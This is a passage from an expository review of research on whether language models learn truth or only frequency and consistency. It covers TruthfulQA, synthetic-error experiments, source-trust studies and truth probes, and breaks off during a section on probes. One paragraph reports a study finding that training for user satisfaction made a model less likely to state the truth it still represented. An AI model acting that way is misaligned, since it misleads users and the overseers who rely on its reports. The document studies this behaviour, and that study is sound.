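Real falsehoods fall somewhere between random noise and a single rival doctrine. Suppose half of all writers are reliable and the other half are split equally among ten sects, each with its own complete set of false attributes. Knowing which of the eleven groups is writing reduces uncertainty about the next attribute by 2.66 bits, while knowing only whether the writer is reliable reduces it by 1 bit. Most of the benefit therefore comes from learning each doctrine separately, as we would expect if a predictor models many authors. A general variable for reliability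 is most useful on subjects where the network has not yet learned what a particular sect believes.

Even then, the variable might not be truth. According to Miani and colleagues, people accept incompatible conspiracy theories because the theories all claim that the official account is wrong. A variable for "accepts the official account" would improve predictions of such writers just as much as one for "gets things right", and the two would agree wherever the official account is correct. They would differ in a corpus from 1850, where the "accepts the official account" variable would group the few writers who blamed cholera on water with the cranks.

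## The view that a predictor follows frequency and consistency, not truth

Sceptics think that a network learns what its corpus repeats often and what follows a regular pattern, and that it learns true statements only because they tend to be frequent and regular. In 1850, for example, most pages about cholera blamed foul air, so a network trained to predict those pages would have lowered its loss by blaming foul air too.

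### The argument from the loss

The loss depends only on the text and the probabilities that the model gives it. Suppose a battle took place on 4 May, but every surviving source gives 3 May. Training on those sources produces the same network as it would if the battle had taken place on 3 May, because the text is the same.

Defenders of the actual-world view can reply that if events had been different, the text usually would be too, because the same events shape what many people write. Sceptics can accept this, since following frequency leads to the truth wherever most writers are right. The two sides disagree about falsehoods that are common or well organised, which sceptics expect a model to repeat.

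"Frequent" has to mean frequent in similar contexts, which makes the view hard to refute with models trained on ordinary text. Whenever a model gets something right, a defender of the view can suggest a context in which most writers get it right. Only an experimenter who controls the training corpus can rule that out.

### No independent way to check

The philosophical paper *Language Without Propositions* (2026) describes a related difficulty, the "truth source problem". It argues that the corpus contains many true statements but does not reliably mark them as true. Users may be mistaken or may try to mislead a chatbot, and web search results are no more certain. Even a model that represented truth internally would therefore have no reliable way to verify a particular claim, whereas a person who doubts the printed length of a bridge can measure it.

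The paper also cites evidence that the myth that people use only 10 per cent of their brains appears in text much more often than the correct statement. Such a comparison probably makes the corpus look less accurate than it is. Hardly anyone has a reason to write that people use their whole brain except to correct the myth, and a page that corrects the myth has to mention it. A predictor that uses the whole page can tell a correction from an endorsement.

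The argument is also too strong for subjects like arithmetic, because a model that has learned to multiply can detect a wrong product without relying on the writer. But the model learned to multiply from text too, and if that text had been split evenly between two rules, the model would not have learned from it which one was right.

### TruthfulQA and popular misconceptions

The best-known evidence for the sceptical view is *TruthfulQA*, the question set on which Joshi and colleagues later trained Alpaca. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) distinguished two reasons why a model might give a false answer. It may have learned its corpus badly, as when GPT-3 answered that 1,241 times 123 is 14,812 (the correct product is 152,643). Or it may have learned its corpus well and given a false answer that the corpus favours, which they called an imitative falsehood. Larger models fit their corpus more closely,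 so they should make fewer arithmetic mistakes but repeat more myths.

TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, on subjects from health to law. The best model tested, the largest version of GPT-3, answered 58 per cent truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for a person with internet access. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 explained what a mirror is, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17 per cent less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. GPT-3 also presented fiction as fact, claiming that all artificial intelligences follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's stories.

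Lin and colleagues chose about half of the questions by discarding drafts that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which could have made the set unfair to large models. But they did not use GPT-Neo/J to choose questions, and it showed the same trend. They also turned some of the questions into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words in each. Larger models did better on these, so the form of the questions did not explain the trend.

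A more serious weakness is that the scoring counts "no comment" as truthful. Only 21 per cent of the best model's answers were both true and informative. Small models were less informative than large ones, so vague or irrelevant answers probably explain part of their lead in truthfulness. Larger models still did worse on a multiple-choice version, which doesn't allow such answers, although no model did significantly better than guessing.

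This weakness also affects the case for the many-authors view, because Andreas's example of the careful professor comes from this benchmark. Lin and colleagues found that changing the prompt did not significantly change the share of answers that were both true and informative, so GPT-3 seems to have imitated the professor's caution more than the knowledge.

### How later models score

The trend with size has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, was probably close to human level. It also reports that base models seem to improve with size, though it is unclear whether this holds when models write their own answers.

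Scores on the original multiple-choice version are less reliable. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout, showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6 per cent without seeing the questions. Wrong options were often paraphrases of each other, so a model could score higher by choosing the odd one out. The benchmark's creators replaced this version with one that offers a choice between one true and one false answer. Models that did well on the old version also did well on the new one, which suggests they had not relied much on this shortcut.

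The reversal refutes the simple claim that better prediction leads models to repeat more myths, but not the sceptical view as a whole. Larger models are also better at recognising contexts, and a direct question about a famous myth often introduces a page that debunks it. Newer corpora probably also include discussions of TruthfulQA. A model could improve for either reason while still matching what people write.

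Base models also remain much less truthful than chat models of similar general ability, so post-training accounts for much of the chat models' truthfulness. Whether post-training helps depends on what it rewards. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model's claims with the information it had, before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. The association between the two fell from 0.58 to 0.27, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The researchers believe that the model still represented the truth but had become less likely to report it.

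More recent evidence on base models is mixed. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Olmo 3 models obvious claims correctly labelled true or false, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan (false). The models then had to judge claims that sound false but are true, or the reverse, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there (true). A model that had learned only what sounds true would do badly on the second set.

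During training, the models repeatedly switched between following what is true and what sounds true, while their scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. On arithmetic questions with a tempting but wrong pattern in the examples, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion tokens, zero after 2.19 trillion and 82 per cent after 2.21 trillion. The researchers suggest that general and shallow methods compete for space in the network, and that the latest training text may determine which one the model uses. If so, a base model can learn to distinguish true claims from plausible ones and still not do so consistently.

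### Whether errors agree

If models' errors were independent, taking the most popular answer from several models could remove most of them. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models, collecting 25 answers per question from each. No method of combining the 125 answers was consistently better than a single answer. On mathematical problems that more than one model got wrong, the models agreed on the same wrong answer 53 per cent of the time. When uncertain, models also predicted each other's answers better than they identified the truth.

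Legal questions show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

Models that learn the same misconceptions from overlapping corpora would be expected to share errors, but shared errors have at least one other cause. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models random characters and made them choose a letter from A to D, some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance. These experiments also used finished assistants and did not vary their training. To find out how shared errors affect what a network learns, a researcher has to put them into the corpus deliberately.

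### One right solution and one wrong one

Krestnikov did this with mathematics. The main corpus has 5,000 problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. The correct answer is 2x + 15. In the version with random errors, a slip in one step might give 2x + 11, and other problems contain unrelated slips. In the version with coherent errors, the incorrect solutions to all problems of the same type make the same mistake, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket, which here gives 6x + 5 − 4x, or 2x + 5.

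An ideal predictor would put half its probability on correct solutions in both versions, since half of the solutions in the corpus are correct. If a network puts more than half on them, the cause is how networks learn, not the loss.

A natural measure of this is how often the network gives the correct solution a higher probability than one incorrect solution. When errors are random, this measure exaggerates the network's preference for correct solutions. Suppose that a problem has ten possible slips and that the network matches the corpus perfectly, giving the correct solution a probability of 50 per cent and each slip 5 per cent. The correct solution wins every comparison by ten to one, although the incorrect solutions together are just as likely.

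The revised version of the paper, from November 2026, therefore compares the correct solution with every error that the corpus generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(error) over all possible errors]

A network that matches the corpus scores exactly 50 per cent. When the errors were random, a network with 86 million parameters scored 59.0 per cent. It scored 59.4 per cent on a second corpus, in which each problem has only one solution, right or wrong. The preference for correct solutions is therefore real, but it is about 9 points above an even split. Comparing the correct solution with a single error would have overstated this preference, since the correct solution's share would have been 77.6 per cent and it won 87.4 per cent of such comparisons.

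The preference for correct solutions disappears when the incorrect ones follow one coherent rule. In the main corpus, the shares ranged from 43.5 to 48.8 per cent across network sizes. They fell below 50 per cent mostly because the incorrect solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. In the second corpus, the share was 50.1 per cent for the 86-million-parameter network.

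These results fit the sceptical view better than the view that training favours truth itself. Correct mathematics had an advantage over random errors because only the correct answers followed consistent rules, and it lost that advantage when the errors followed consistent rules too. Many facts, such as the dates of battles, follow no rule, so they may lack even this advantage over a repeated falsehood.

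Random errors can still do less damage to a model's answers than one would expect from the 59 per cent. If a model gives its single most probable answer, it can be right even when the correct answer has less than half the probability, because the rest is split among different wrong answers. The 86-million-parameter network solved 52.8 per cent of problems after training with random errors and 35.5 per cent after training with coherent ones.

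### When errors are in the majority

Krestnikov also varied the proportion of errors. When coherent errors made up 60 per cent of the data, the smallest network, with 3.5 million parameters, gave the incorrect solution the higher probability in 72 per cent of pairs. When they made up 80 per cent, this rose to 90 per cent of pairs. Comparing the solutions in pairs is fair because each problem has only one possible incorrect solution. These percentages are shares of pairs, not the probabilities the network assigned. A network that matched a 60:40 split exactly would give the incorrect solution the higher probability in every pair.

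Correct solutions did better when the errors were random. With four different random errors for every correct solution, correct solutions made up 20 per cent of those in the corpus, but the 86-million-parameter network gave them a share of 36 per cent.

### Errors that a network can predict

Another experiment varied how easily a network could predict which error would appear. Each wrong answer to a multiplication problem was the right answer plus an offset. In one version, the offset depended on the last digit of one of the numbers, so a network could learn which wrong answer to expect. In other versions, it depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, or on a calculation that no network in the experiment learned.

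| How the corpus chose its wrong answers | Share for the correct answer, 474 million parameters (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9 |
| By a calculation that the networks did not learn | 54.8 |
| By the sum of three digits | 48.8 |
| By the sum of two digits | 49.2 |
| By one digit | 43.4 |
| By one coherent rule, as in the main experiment | 49.9 |
| No wrong answers in the corpus | 97.2 |

The two top rows show that a hidden rule does not give the errors an advantage if the network cannot learn it. With the one-digit rule, the correct answer's share stayed between 43 and 45 per cent in networks from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, so greater size did not bring it back above 50 per cent. With random errors, the share stayed between 54 and 57 per cent across the same sizes.

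A share of 43 per cent does not necessarily mean that the network favoured the false system. Compared only with the wrong answer given by the rule, the correct answer still had 65 per cent of the probability. The rest of the false probability was on wrong answers that the rule would not have given for that problem. The network may have partly adopted the rule, or it may only have become less confident in its multiplication. Krestnikov deleted the networks after testing them and could not tell these explanations apart.

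### Withdrawn claims and an exception

The revised paper withdraws three claims from the first version. One was that a network prefers the truth more strongly as the false system becomes more complex. As the number of false rules rose from one to ten, correct solutions won more pairwise comparisons because the errors were spread over more possible answers, but the correct solutions' share of the probability fell from 48 to 39 per cent. Another was that coherent errors beat the truth, but this result turned out to be an effect of length. The third was that networks of every size prefer the truth to random errors.

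The smallest networks in the main experiment scored as low as 18.6 per cent when the corpus contained random errors, but this is weak evidence of whether they favour correct answers. A network that cannot do the mathematics spreads its probability over many wrong answers whatever its corpus contains. Even with no errors in the corpus, the smallest network scored only 64 per cent on a related test.

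One coherent false rule did lose to the truth in a series of experiments that varied how many constants a false rule used. The correct solution had a share of 55.6 per cent against the rule with a single constant in a network with 86 million parameters, and a higher share in smaller networks. The claim that networks never filter out coherent errors is therefore too strong, even for these experiments. Nobody has explained why this rule did worse than the other coherent ones.

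The results may also not extend to other subjects or to larger models. Most of the experiments use formal mathematics. A test on Wikipedia replaced the names of people, places and other things, each with the same substitute throughout. Networks preferred the original paragraph in 46 to 49 per cent of pairs, so they didn't filter out the false version there either. When the replacements were random, this measure was useless because each name had thousands of possible substitutes. Krestnikov trained the networks with more than a billion parameters only twice for each condition, on less than half of their corpus, and makes no claims about commercial models.

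### Falsehoods that conflict with other facts

Defenders of the actual-world view can reply that few real falsehoods stay consistent with everything else people know. Nothing else in Krestnikov's corpus contradicted the false algebra, but outside the experiment, someone who expands brackets wrongly also miscalculates floor areas and writes programs that fail.

Two of Krestnikov's smaller experiments give this reply some support. When problems with coherent errors included checks that drew on another area of mathematics, the correct solution won 60.5 per cent of pairwise comparisons at 86 million parameters, up from 51.4 per cent. The gain was larger in smaller networks. In another experiment, making correct problems from other areas a quarter of the mix raised the score on derivatives from 35 to 56 per cent, but the score dropped when they made up half. Krestnikov measured both effects only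 by pairwise comparison, so their size is unknown.

A direct test could use a thousand invented bridges, each with a true length and a rumoured length, and equal numbers of documents stating each length. Three corpora would contain these documents plus some others. In the first, the other documents never mention the lengths but give facts that depend on them, such as how long the walk across takes, and these facts all fit the true lengths. In the second, half of these facts fit the true lengths and half fit the rumoured ones. In the third, the other documents are about something unrelated, to keep the amount of text the same.

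The experimenter should include a question that no document answers, such as how many lamp posts a bridge needs if they stand 20 metres apart. Asking only for the lengths is not enough, because direct statements of length are evenly divided in all three corpora and an ideal predictor would give each length a probability of one half. If the earlier reply is right, a network trained on the first corpus should base its lamp-post answer on the true length, and the other two should show no preference. If all three networks are evenly split, connections between facts do not protect a model from a rumour.

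Sceptics could accept either result, because "true" is only a label in an invented world. But a positive result would make their view matter less in practice, since a predictor that follows consistency would then usually follow the truth too.

### What the five views predict

The views make different predictions about base models. The predictions below are for the pure form of each view. A sceptic might say that a predictor follows surface features, such as a formal style, as well as frequency and consistency.

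| View | Source trust | Truth probes | Labelled fiction | Contested claims | Models trained on old text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual world | The model favours sources that fit known facts | Follow the facts, whoever is speaking | Stays out of factual answers | Same answer however the question is framed | Correct some errors of the period if the texts contain enough evidence |
| Many narrated worlds | The source indicates which world the text describes | Follow what holds in the current text | Holds only within the story | Answer follows the framing | Describe the world as the texts present it |
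| Many authors' beliefs | The model learns what each source believes but does not rank them | Follow the current writer's beliefs | Does not count as the writer's belief | Answer follows the apparent writer | Reproduce the period's disagreements |
| Truth as a hidden variable | A source's record on one subject affects trust on others | Work across subjects and respond to the writer's reliability | The label reduces trust in the claims | Answer follows writers who are reliable elsewhere | Follow the most reliable writers of the period, even if they are few |
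| Frequency and consistency | The most repeated claim wins, whatever its source | Follow how common or plausible a statement is | Affects factual answers if repeated often enough | Answer follows the majority of similar texts | Repeat the majority view of the period |

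## Whether models learn which sources to trust

A text predictor can treat a medical journal differently from a gossip site in two ways. It can recognise which one it is reading and predict the kind of claims that source makes. It can also learn more from the journal during training, so that the journal influences its answers more than the gossip site does, even when a prompt mentions no source. Recognising sources directly lowers the training loss, so we should expect models to be able to do it. Learning more from reliable sources is less expected, but it would help explain how a model trained on text full of errors can give accurate answers.

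### Recognising a source in a prompt

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or organisation. They attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much the attribution changed the probability of each answer. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Writing style can't explain this, because all the tables had the same format. But repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference.

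Real news outlets had much less influence. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then gave them a figure from a named outlet and asked again. When two outlets gave the same figure for the same question, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable outlet in only 51 or 52 per cent of comparisons. An outlet's popularity influenced the models about twice as much as its reliability did, though both effects were small.

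The models had learned something about the outlets' reliability. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with published ones, but they made little use of this knowledge unless the prompt told them to rate the outlet first. Larger and newer models were better at accepting figures closer to the truth, but no better at weighing sources.

Prompts can also state how reliable a source is. Suppose a question has four options and a source is right with probability a, with its errors spread evenly over the wrong options. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the option it names should be multiplied by

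3a / (1 − a)

On a question with four options, an answer from a source that is right 90 per cent of the time should multiply the odds of the named option over any other by 27, if the source's errors are spread evenly. The factor is 1 for a source that guesses and 0 for a source that is always wrong. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found that two models, Gemma and Qwen, moved towards the named option even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 25 per cent or zero. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Gemma did respond to the stated figure, adopting 1.3 per cent of wrong answers from a source described as 20 per cent reliable and 58.6 per cent from one described as 90 per cent reliable. A version of Qwen adopted wrong answers from both sources at similar rates.

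Most of these models are base models that were trained further to be assistants. Even if an assistant ignores an outlet's reputation, its base model may still predict the outlet's articles very well.

### Random tags and new definitions

Testing whether a source's record affects what a model learns from it requires sources that were absent from the model's earlier training data. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) used two random six-character strings, called tags, as the sources. They used a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and six questions about each of 4,000 famous people, such as when the person was born and what they did. They replaced people's names with meaningless aliases. They also wrote definitions, each made up of a tag, an alias and a name, to state that the alias stands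 for that person.

The model went through two stages of further training. The examples below show what it received in each stage.

| Stage | Tag | Definition | Questions and answers about the alias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable | "xyz" is Cleopatra | Agree with the definition: xyz was a queen |
| 1 | Unreliable | "abc" is Socrates | Disagree with it: abc lived in the UK |
| 2 | Reliable | "bgn" is Darwin | None |
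| 2 | Unreliable | "qwe" is Curie | None |

Each definition and each question was a separate document, so the model could learn how reliable a tag was only by connecting documents. When the researchers asked about the new aliases after the second stage, the model was more likely to answer as if bgn were Darwin than as if qwe were Curie. The difference was small but held up over 20 runs with new tags and aliases.

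The second stage contained no questions, so nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. The model learned to predict both sets of definitions equally well, but it used one set more than the other to answer questions. The researchers call using a definition in this way internalising it. They call the effect implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training on some documents changed how the model learned from later ones. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the effect as the model inferring from its training data that one source is reliable.

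The researchers also made the tags less reliable. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored them. When the reliable tag was right 95 per cent of the time and the unreliable tag was wrong 95 per cent of the time, the model relied more on a tag's reputation than on evidence about individual definitions. It internalised the reliable tag's occasional false definitions more than the unreliable tag's occasional true ones, even though the training questions showed which definitions were true.

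### Model size and the neutral tag

Among Pythia models, the effect became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. The researchers had expected this, since a model can't detect that a definition is wrong unless it has learned, for example, that Socrates did not live in the UK. A much smaller network, trained from scratch on number puzzles that required no outside knowledge, also showed a weak effect. Missing facts may therefore limit small models more than an inability to learn how reliable a source has been.

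In the second stage, the researchers also used a third tag that the model had never seen. If the model had learned to trust one tag and distrust the other, it should have internalised definitions with the new tag less than those with the reliable tag and more than those with the unreliable one. But when asked directly for the name behind an alias, it did better with the new tag than with the reliable one. The researchers don't know why. When they merged the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag, as expected.

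The gap between the original tags may come largely from models learning to ignore the unreliable tag. But that would not explain why a source with a perfect record did worse than an unknown source. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that models learn to discount bad sources than that they learn to trust good ones.

### How training could produce the effect

The researchers' main hypothesis concerns the gradient of each training example, which is the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss on that example fastest. If the gradient for the definition "bgn is Darwin" points in nearly the same direction as the gradient for "What did bgn do? Scientist", training on the definition also improves the answer. If the two gradients are unrelated, the model can memorise the definition without getting better at answering the question.

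In the first stage, aligning the gradients of reliable definitions with those of their questions raises the loss less than doing the same for unreliable definitions. Training could therefore move the model to a point where whatever it learns from text with the reliable tag carries over to questions. The researchers measured the gradients for the second-stage definitions before the model trained on them. By the usual measure of alignment, the gradients for definitions with the reliable tag were better aligned with those for their questions.

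It is less clear why training favours such a point. One possible reason is that training on small batches of examples tends to favour parameters at which the gradients of different batches agree. This tendency weakens as batches get larger. The effect also weakened with larger batches and practically disappeared when each update used all the data, but the model then did worse on everything, so the test is inconclusive.

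Alternatively, the model might store which tag introduced an alias and retrieve it before answering. This seems unlikely, at least for definitions in the standard word order, because probes could not recover the tag from the model's activations when it answered questions. The model may therefore have learned less from the unreliable source without storing the fact that it was unreliable.

### When most of the text is junk

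In the tag experiment, a reliable source was one that helped to predict other documents. A source can also help because its facts come up often. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) studied this in *Physics of Language Models* by training networks from scratch on generated biographies of invented people, with details such as birth dates and employers. They estimated how many bits of this information each network stored. When each fact appeared 100 times and there was no other text, the networks could store about 1 bit per parameter.

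The researchers then filled seven eighths of the training text with junk biographies of 100 million other people, so many that none appeared often enough for the network to learn it. The useful biographies still appeared 100 times each, but the network's capacity for them fell by a factor of up to 20. Repeating the useful biographies more often restored most of that capacity. Adding the same special token to the start of each one worked much faster.

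| Times each useful fact appeared | Capacity with junk, relative to 100 appearances without junk | The same, with a marker on useful text |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/20 | 1/2 |
| 300 | 1/3 | No loss |
| 600 | 2/3 | Not reported |
| 1,000 | About 3/4 | Not reported |

The network could learn that the marker indicated useful text only because facts after the marker came up again and other facts did not. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to a domain name such as wikipedia.org and conclude that models can learn on their own which websites are rich in knowledge.

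Frequency explains this result at least as well as accuracy does, so the result is not evidence that models can find out which websites are accurate. The junk biographies were no less true than the useful ones. The only difference was that there were so many of them that each appeared rarely. Junk about only 1,000 people, repeated many times, did no harm. By this standard, a propaganda site that keeps repeating the same claims would count as a rich source.

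### Web addresses in real training text

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried the idea on real web pages. For the first 90 per cent of training, they put each page's domain name before its text. They left it out for the last 10 per cent so that the model would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 per cent on ten benchmarks. With ordinary training, the model averaged 55.7 per cent after the same number of tokens and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7 per cent.

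Replacing each domain name with a random string gave the same average of 56.7 per cent, so the model apparently needs only a label that shows which pages belong together, not a meaningful name such as "wikipedia". It may use these labels to identify which groups are worth learning from, as in the junk experiment, or it may just organise what it learns by group, regardless of quality. Gao and colleagues suggest both explanations and have no evidence to decide between them.

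Later experiments labelled pages by quality directly. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained on 60 billion tokens with full web addresses matched one trained on 100 billion without them, but quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) found that the labels had been too coarse, with quality scores rounded to three levels. With scores at least ten times finer, the model learned about as fast as with web addresses. But these scores rate how educational a page is, so a well-written page of false history could score highly.

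Fan and colleagues also started every document with five new tokens that had no assigned meaning and carried no information about the source. The final model still did slightly better than one trained the ordinary way, and its attention to the tokens reflected the quality of the text. This suggests that a model can detect a document's quality from the text itself.

Domain names also affect how a trained model answers. Gao and colleagues' model scored 54.7 per cent on a test of common-sense questions with no domain name in the prompt. It scored 60.9 per cent when the prompt included the name of a trivia site, factmonster.com, and 53.6 per cent when it included the name of the message board 4chan. The model therefore recognises sources in context and answers in the way it has learned to associate with them. Invented domains such as factquizmaster.com also raised the score, so the effect depends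 partly on the words in the name and not just on a site's record.

### When labels do harm

Labelling sources has a drawback, which is easiest to see when the sources are artificial. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, generated sequences from artificial grammars. Each grammar was defined by five choices, each between two sets of rules, so there were 32 possible grammars. Half of the training sequences had labels that revealed some or all of these choices. The researchers then gave the trained networks the start of an unlabelled sequence and checked whether the networks completed it grammatically.

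| Choices revealed in training | Correct after 5 tokens (%) | After 10 | After 25 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 83.4 |
| One | 80.2 | 82.0 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
| Three | 7.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 85.6 |
| All five | 0.0 | 74.0 | 83.0 | 82.4 |

Networks trained with detailed labels failed almost completely on short prompts, but with longer prompts they caught up with the network trained without labels, and some did slightly better. The average loss on unlabelled text was practically the same for all the networks, so a failure this large may not show up in the loss that training minimises.

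In terms of the mixture formula, labels make it easier to learn how each source writes, but they give the network less practice at inferring the source from the text. Probes confirmed that, after reading a few tokens, the networks trained with detailed labels represented the grammar less accurately than the network trained without labels.

The networks in this experiment learned to recognise sources from short texts because the task required it. Labelling every page in a real corpus as reliable or unreliable might similarly make a model worse at judging unlabelled text. The experiment doesn't show this for reliability, though, because its grammars differed only in their rules.

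### Which biography a model learns

Real pages rarely carry a tag showing how reliable their source is, but they differ in style. When two claims conflict and nothing distinguishes their sources, models tend to learn both. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reports that four models trained on conflicting facts each gave the two versions nearly equal probabilities, such as 0.43 and 0.41 for a version of GPT-2.

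Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether style affects which of two conflicting accounts a model favors. They invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting sets of five biographies for each. One set might read like newspaper articles and the other like novels ("Once upon a time, specifically on October 22, 1803"). They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on both sets, then counted how often the model gave a higher probability to the version from the more formal or better-spelled set.

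| Comparison | All facts (%) | Birth dates (%) | Employers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over novel | 63.9 | 80.1 | 55.0 |
| Scientific report over novel | 61.8 | 75.5 | 60.2 |
| Newspaper over social media | 60.7 | 77.6 | 52.5 |
| Scientific report over social media | 59.1 | 76.0 | 54.3 |
| Correct over poor spelling | 59.5 | 74.5 | 54.0 |
| Newspaper over scientific report | 50.3 | 48.3 | 50.3 |

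The model favoured formal and correctly spelled text, most clearly for birth dates. Even an 80 per cent preference could reflect a small difference in probability, as with Krestnikov's pairwise comparisons. Three other models shared the preferences, including two Chinese models tested in Chinese. Larger Pythia models had a stronger preference for newspapers over social media.

The model still favoured newspapers when the researchers rewrote the short, plain test statements in the style of a novel. This suggests that the preference wasn't simply due to formal text being more similar to the original statements.

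### Reliability or style

These results could mean that models simply prefer formal text, which was the worry about Joshi and colleagues' persona hypothesis. Li and colleagues propose instead that a model favours claims with any feature that tended to appear in training text that agreed with the rest. Newspapers agree with other sources more often than novels do, so the model would learn to favour claims written in newspaper style.

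They tested this by making newspaper style unreliable. For some of the invented people, they added biographies in a neutral style that supported one of the two versions. They then tested the model on other people, for whom it had seen only the conflicting newspaper and novel versions. When the neutral biographies supported the newspaper and novel versions equally often, the model's preference for newspapers disappeared. When nine out of ten supported the novel version, the model preferred novels.

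The model does follow style, but it can quickly learn to prefer the opposite style. The same method worked with invented newspaper names, which had no prior reputation, and even with sources that differed only in whether a volume number was above or below 1,000. Formality itself is therefore unlikely to explain the model's preference. However, the researchers changed the preference through further training, so the experiment does not prove that it originally arose in the same way.

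If most of the neutral biographies had repeated a rumour, though, the model would have learned to trust the source that spread it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly warn that a source repeating a conspiracy theory or common misunderstanding can look reliable because many other documents repeat it too.

Both groups also tested trust only on the kind of facts that had established it. On the hidden-variable view, a source's record on one subject should affect how much a model trusts it on unrelated subjects. To test this, an experimenter could write two almanacs that give conflicting descriptions of the same invented towns. One would contain correct multiplication tables, and the other would contain tables with errors unrelated to one another. If a network learned more about the towns from the almanac with the correct tables, trust would have carried over from arithmetic to geography.

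A second version could test whether a network favors accurate sources or sources that agree with the rest of the corpus. The rest of the corpus would give correct products for most numbers but repeat the same wrong answers for a few. One almanac would correct those answers and the other would copy them. If the network learned more about the towns from the almanac that copied the mistakes, that would indicate that it favors agreement over accuracy.

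## Whether truth probes find truth or something correlated with it

Experiments on source trust mostly measure a model's answers, which may differ from what its activations contain. A truth probe reads the activations directly. To train one, researchers run labelled true and false statements through a model, record the activations at one position, usually the last word or the full stop, and fit a linear classifier to them. The classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold, and its weights define a truth direction.

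If a probe classifies new statements correctly, the activations contain something that correlates with the labels. That might be truth, but it might also be another property that true statements usually have. Researchers can rule out such a property only by testing the probe on true statements that lack it or false statements that have it.

| What the probe may have found | Statements where it differs from truth |
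|---|---|
| How likely the wording is | "Paris is not in Japan", which is true but has an unlikely ending |
| How often the corpus makes the claim | Popular myths and rarely mentioned facts |
| What most people believe | Answers that most people get wrong, even if they seldom write about them |
| What the current speaker would say | Claims about the Earth in the voice of a flat-earther |

### Cities, Spanish words and numbers

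In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used three sizes of Llama 2 and statements simple enough for the models to have learned: which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, and which of two numbers is larger.

They first looked for the place where a model might represent truth. They had it label the claim that Chicago is in Canada as true or false, then copied in activations from a version of the text that said Toronto instead, one position and layer at a time. Copying activations at the city's name or at the point where the model was about to answer changed the label, as expected. Copying them at the end of the statement, on the last word and the full stop, also changed the label, so they took their activations from there.

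Their preferred probe uses the simplest possible direction, the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with more than 95 per cent accuracy, provided the training data included both "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements of these two kinds separated in opposite directions, so the most prominent feature was probably not truth. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they separated in the same direction.

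Likelihood does not explain these results. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model ranks France as the most probable country, which makes the sentence false. For negated statements about Spanish translations, the correlation between truth and log probability was −0.89. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to tell likely from unlikely endings of text that stated no facts. These probes did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones on some sets where truth and likelihood conflicted.

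To test whether the model used the direction, they added it to the activations of false Spanish translations and subtracted it from those of true ones. A score of 0 means the model's labels did not change, and 1 means it labelled false statements "true" as confidently as it had labelled true ones, or the reverse for true statements. A direction found from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for false statements and 0.97 for true ones in the 13-billion-parameter model.

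This causal evidence is weaker than it looks, because the direction for likely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 on the same test. Truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95 on the plain Spanish translations, so changing either could change the labels. Simple, uncontroversial statements also cannot separate truth from common belief, as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge, because hardly anyone is wrong about facts such as where Paris is.

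### Searching without labels

Human labels contain mistakes. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find truth without using labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts by turning each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They then subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word.

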